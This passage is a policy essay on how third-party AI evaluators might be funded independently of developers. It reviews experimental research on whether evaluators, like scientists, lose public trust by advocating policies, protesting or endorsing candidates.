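Koivula and Tlaie make the most detailed proposal for pooled funding. Each developer would pay perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie estimated that this would come to $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. Even $10 million would cover several of the months-long audits that Brundage and colleagues think would cost $1 million or more each.

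They take their inspiration from Germany, where a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed someone. More than 20 business owners then set up an association to inspect and insure boilers, and that association grew into the TÜV inspection system. The insurance may have mattered as much as the owners joining together, because an insurer loses money when its inspector misses a crack.

Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to start the fund, and an independent nonprofit to run it. If payment were voluntary, a company that disliked a report could still reduce its contribution. A compulsory levy like the one that supports the PCAOB would prevent this, but legislators would have to pass it.

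Government money would free evaluators from depending on developers and private donors, but it would expose them to pressure like that on the American testing centre in 2026, when the administration stopped it from publishing assessments.

Random assignment does the most to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, but it would be difficult in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a few evaluators can test a frontier model thoroughly, and an expert on biological weapons can't replace an expert on scheming. An agency could draw at random among evaluators with the right skills, but this doesn't achieve much if there are only two. The agency would also need legal power to make the developer accept the evaluator it drew, and Illinois has left the choice to the developer.

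Cooling-off periods are easier to write into law, but they would keep scarce experts out of work they are good at. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that evaluators who work with a single company should rotate after a set period. Gujarat's old rules limited how long an auditor could stay with a plant, but auditors still reported false readings. Each new auditor had the same reason to please the plant as the last one, so rotation probably does little without a change in who chooses and pays the auditor.

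Disclosure takes almost no effort, and Epoch's experience shows why readers need it. But everyone involved in Gujarat's audits already knew the audits were unreliable, and the auditors were still dishonest.

These proposals focus more on funding than on repeat tests, although AI evaluators could start using repeat tests now for results that don't depend much on judgement. A second team could send a random fifth of SecureBio's prompts to the same version of a model, or rescore a sample of METR's task attempts without knowing the original scores. Developers would have to keep old versions of their models available, and the evaluators would have to trust the second team with their private questions. After a few years, researchers could check whether evaluators paid by developers make different errors from other evaluators.

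## Whether taking a political side costs an evaluator trust

An evaluator that refuses developers' money and publishes its data can still lose a senator's trust by supporting a bill he opposes. People who favour neutral measurement see this as a reason to avoid taking policy positions. Campaigners reply that findings achieve little unless someone makes demands based on them. Researchers have found in experiments, mostly about climate scientists, that the risk depends heavily on what the expert supports.

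### Advocates and honest brokers

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes several roles for experts. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choices in front of decision makers, often to one. An honest broker tries to clarify the choices and sometimes adds new ones. Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website, which lists customers' options without telling them which to choose. He thinks a healthy democracy needs both roles.

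Suppose a Senate committee wants outsiders to check AI developers. An advocate would urge it to pass the FRONTIER Act. An honest broker would compare that bill with a state testing institute, voluntary embedded evaluators, and yearly compliance audits like those in Illinois, and explain what each would cost and what it could miss. When METR measures time horizons, it answers a factual question, a role Pielke calls the science arbiter. Most of its published work neither advocates a policy nor compares policy options.

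Pielke doubts that one person can be an honest broker on a heated issue, because everyone has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant. He recommends committees with recognised authority and good links to policymakers. The panel behind the International AI Safety Report has those links, though it reviews evidence and doesn't compare policies. A small evaluator would find it harder to be an honest broker, partly because most of the policy options would create more demand for its work.

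He also warns about the "stealth issue advocate", who promotes a policy while claiming only to report the science. David Sacks came close to accusing evaluators of this when he said tests for scheming were designed to grab headlines. An evaluator can't rebut that charge by staying silent about policy, because a stealth advocate would do the same.

### Scientists who recommend a policy

In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given. Wilson's statements covered six levels of advocacy, from reporting the amount of carbon dioxide in the air to recommending specific policies, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*.

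*Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article in The Conversation by one of the researchers, reports that people found Wilson as credible when he called for action on climate change as when he described new evidence. He kept his credibility even when he argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power plants, and lost some only when he called for more nuclear plants.

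Participants rated all of Wilson's statements as more scientific than political, so the experiment didn't test party politics. Conservatives trusted him less whether or not he advocated anything, which suggests that avoiding advocacy wouldn't have gained their trust. When the study came out, the climate scientist Simon Donner warned that it should "not be mistaken as a green light" for scientists to say anything they like, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

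Several of the same researchers then varied the topic in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017). They asked 2,453 American adults to read a newspaper opinion piece by Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the danger. A second added a mild proposal, such as a law requiring hand-washing signs in restaurants. A third added a more contested one, such as compulsory yearly flu shots.

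Calling for compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale. The mild climate proposal raised it by 0.29 points, and both proposals about severe weather raised it by more than a quarter of a point. The other four comparisons showed no clear difference. One of those was the contested climate proposal, so controversy alone doesn't explain the flu result.

A Dutch experiment also found a benefit from advocacy. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 people an article by a fictional professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. Readers found him more credible when he urged them to remove their tiles than when he only gave the facts, mainly because he seemed to care more about society. But few people have strong political feelings about garden tiles, so the result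 may not apply to more divisive issues.

*Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, however, cites a 2020 study by Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland in which people tended to trust climate scientists less after reading that individuals or governments needed to change what they do. Recommending a policy can therefore reduce trust in an expert, but the fear that any recommendation ruins an expert's reputation seems exaggerated.

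### Scientists who protest

Two experiments on protest seem to disagree, largely because they made different comparisons. *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) described protests against oil and gas drilling to 2,856 Americans. Participants found a scientist who joined a protest no less credible than one who only endorsed it, and neither made them more supportive of the protesters' policy. The study did not include a scientist who neither joined nor endorsed the protest, so it can't show how endorsing a protest affects credibility.

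In the first experiment in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026), 491 Americans rated a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians slightly less competent than one who gave public lectures (5.44 against 5.65 on a seven-point scale). The participants agreed with the two scientists' messages about equally.

In the second experiment, 636 participants rated the credibility of a scientist's findings at 6.71 out of 10 if police had arrested the scientist for helping to block a railway, compared with 8.15 if the scientist only taught and did research. Their trust in the scientist's field also fell, though by less. An evaluator's staff could probably attend a rally without losing much trust, but an arrest would give critics a reason to doubt the organisation's measurements.

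### Scientists who back a party

Supporting a candidate can damage trust much more. The journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for US president in 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) surveyed 4,260 American adults the following summer. A randomly chosen half read a summary of the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design.

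Because of the endorsement, Trump supporters' trust that Nature was well informed fell by 0.85 standard deviations, and their trust that it was unbiased fell by 0.63. These are large effects for a single short message. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, which did little to offset the loss.

Zhang also offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, while the Delta variant was spreading. About 37% of Trump supporters who hadn't seen the endorsement asked for Nature's article, compared with about 23% of those who had. Seeing the endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. It didn't noticeably change anyone's opinion of either candidate.

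Zhang measured these effects only once, so the experiment does not show how long they last. Zhang also did not test whether Nature would have lost less trust by criticising Trump's handling of the pandemic without endorsing his opponent. This matters to an evaluator, which is more likely to criticise an administration's AI policy than to endorse a candidate.

Milder signs of party loyalty also reduce trust. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) showed profiles of invented academics, with posts based on real tweets, to a representative sample of 1,700 Americans. They repeated the experiment with 2,000 more people and got the same main results. The table compares each kind of scientist with a politically neutral one.

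| Scientist's posts | Credibility | Willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% lower | 42% lower |
| Moderately Republican | 9% lower | 8% lower |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% lower | 4.5% lower |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% lower | 10.7% lower |

The responses behind these averages differed by party. Democrats trusted neutral and Democratic-leaning scientists about equally, while Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican ones. Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 135 journalists, who rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to include their opinion pieces in a newsletter. The penalties for Democratic scientists were too small to distinguish from zero, probably because many of the journalists were liberal. An evaluator that leaned left might therefore keep its press coverage and not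 notice that it was losing Republican readers.

An evaluator that stays out of party politics can still lose trust. In another test, Republicans trusted economists less when the economists merely shared research that clashed with Republican views. Someone who thinks warnings about AI are a political project could react the same way to METR's measurements.

### Surprise, motives and money

Experts seem to lose more trust when they step outside the role people expect of them. Trump supporters who thought Nature wouldn't endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust in it as those who were sure it had endorsed someone. Beall and colleagues describe a related experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, in which a persuasive message raised trust when the audience expected climate scientists to persuade, and lowered it when the audience expected them to inform. PauseAI can therefore call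 for a pause without surprising anyone, but METR would surprise the people who trust it for its measurements if it did the same.

Most Americans probably couldn't name an evaluator, which makes it harder to predict how much trust one would lose by taking a side. Nature, by contrast, was already famous, and Zhang reminded participants of its prestige. An unknown organisation has less trust to lose, but a voter who first hears of METR because it supports a bill has no earlier impression of it to weigh against that support. Zhang notes that people who are unsure about a source may judge it by whether its message fits what they already believe.

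Beall and colleagues cite a well-established finding that people trust speakers less when they seem to serve their own interests, and more when they argue against those interests. This is awkward for evaluators, who most often recommend more evaluation. Irregular, for example, could earn money from a law that requires security tests. METR accepts no fees from developers, but such a law would still make it more important. An evaluator would sound more believable if it also asked for rules that inconvenience evaluators, such as compulsory repeat tests of its own work.

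*Values in environmental research* cites evidence that people think less of research when they learn that industry paid for it, which supports METR's decision to refuse developers' money. It also reports that American conservatives place more trust in scientists whose work serves economic production, while liberals place more in those who study the harmful effects of production and new technology. Evaluators mostly do the second kind of work, so some conservatives may be wary of them whatever they say about policy.

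### Do people see evaluators as unaffiliated?

Critics of the evaluators talk more about effective altruism and Anthropic than about party loyalty. They can point to real connections, such as the shared donors, board members and former colleagues that Bak-Coleman lists. In October 2025, Sacks, who is also a venture capitalist, accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture, or shaping rules to its own advantage. Evaluators who share Anthropic's worries, and some of its social circle, can look like part of the same campaign.

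The White House dismissed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher who briefly ran the government's testing centre, which suggests that an evaluator with ties to Anthropic can lose the government's trust.

Evaluators' conduct is the best evidence against the charge. METR has twice published reviews criticising Anthropic's risk reports, which an organisation working for Anthropic would have little reason to do. The laws that evaluators' work supports don't fit a simple story of regulatory capture either, since Illinois requires audits only from the largest developers. Still, a wary official may know about the social ties without having read the reviews.

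Politicians on both the left and the right use evaluators' expertise. Josh Hawley, a Republican, chaired the September hearing on AI agents, and Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, convened the private Senate briefing. But a senator may invite a witness because the testimony suits his argument, so an invitation is only weak evidence of trust.

Members of both parties were already voicing concern about AI in June 2025, when a House committee discussed competition with China. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said that anyone who didn't feel urgency "is not paying attention", according to Transformer. Nathaniel Moran, also a Republican, asked about the risks of automating AI research, which METR later studied at Anthropic, and Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether a government could lose control of its own systems. That week, the Republican senators Marsha Blackburn,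 Hawley and Rand Paul reportedly asked their party's leader to drop a proposed ban on state AI rules.

### What people say they want from experts

Surveys about scientists give a rough idea of how much policy advice the public will accept, though they don't cover AI evaluators. Thürmer and colleagues cite an American survey in which 51% agreed that scientists should take an active role in public policy debates, including 67% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans. In another survey they cite, four in ten Americans expected scientists to concentrate on establishing facts and stay out of policy debates. A global survey found that 54% supported advocacy by scientists and 20% opposed it.

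Whether taking a political side costs trust depends on what people are asked. Van Sebille and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans said that climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies. The same study found that advocacy made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective but no less honest or trustworthy. Seeming less objective would still be a problem for an evaluator, because its work depends on people believing that it scores models objectively.

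The partisan gap in public opinion matters more to an evaluator than the national average. A campaign group can succeed with the support of one party's voters, but an evaluator needs people who disagree about regulation to accept the same measurements. A statement that pleases 51% of the public could still make the evaluator less useful in Congress.

### What evaluators do in practice

METR and Apollo both make recommendations. In September they asked the Senate for kinds of rules, such as more public information and more independent evaluation. A senator can agree with these without supporting any particular bill.

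Their staff and board members sometimes go further, as Ajeya Cotra of METR did on her blog after the Hugging Face attack and Apollo's Daniel Kokotajlo did when he called for a legal duty. The experiments are somewhat reassuring. Wilson's advocacy didn't noticeably hurt the reputation of scientists in general, and Nature's endorsement hurt American scientists much less than it hurt Nature. But scientists are a much larger group than METR, and the public may find it harder to separate Cotra from METR.

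Charity law forbids METR from supporting a political candidate. Apollo won't have that restriction as a public benefit corporation, so it may need its own rule.

The table applies the experiments' results to statements an evaluator might make. The estimates are tentative because most of the studies tested reactions to fictional individuals, while evaluators are organisations that inspect companies.

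| Public statement | Example | Likely cost in trust |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement with no recommendation | METR's time-horizon chart | Low, except among people whose politics the result offends |
| A general call for action | Asking for more outside assessment | Low, though listeners may suspect self-interest |
| Support for a specific measure | Asking Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act | Low if both parties support the measure, higher if it divides them |
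| Joining a lawful protest | Speaking at a PauseAI rally | Small for a scientist, untested for an organisation |
| Breaking the law in protest | Blocking the entrance to a data centre | Moderate, with some harm to other evaluators |
| Support for a party or candidate | Endorsing a senator who favours AI regulation | High among the other party's supporters |

Endorsing a candidate seems especially unwise, since Nature lost trust by doing so without changing people's views of the candidates. Advising on a bill is more likely to be worth some loss of trust. An evaluator can explain to a committee why a clause would exclude qualified testers without having to persuade the public, and it can give both parties the same explanation. It can also offer to compare several bills, as an honest broker would, and say openly which one it prefers and what it stands to gain.

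The risk of making a recommendation can change even if the evaluator keeps saying the same thing. Calling for outside testing is fairly safe while Republicans and Democrats sponsor bills on it together. If one party adopts AI safety as its cause and the other rejects it, METR's current recommendations could start to sound like an endorsement of the first party.
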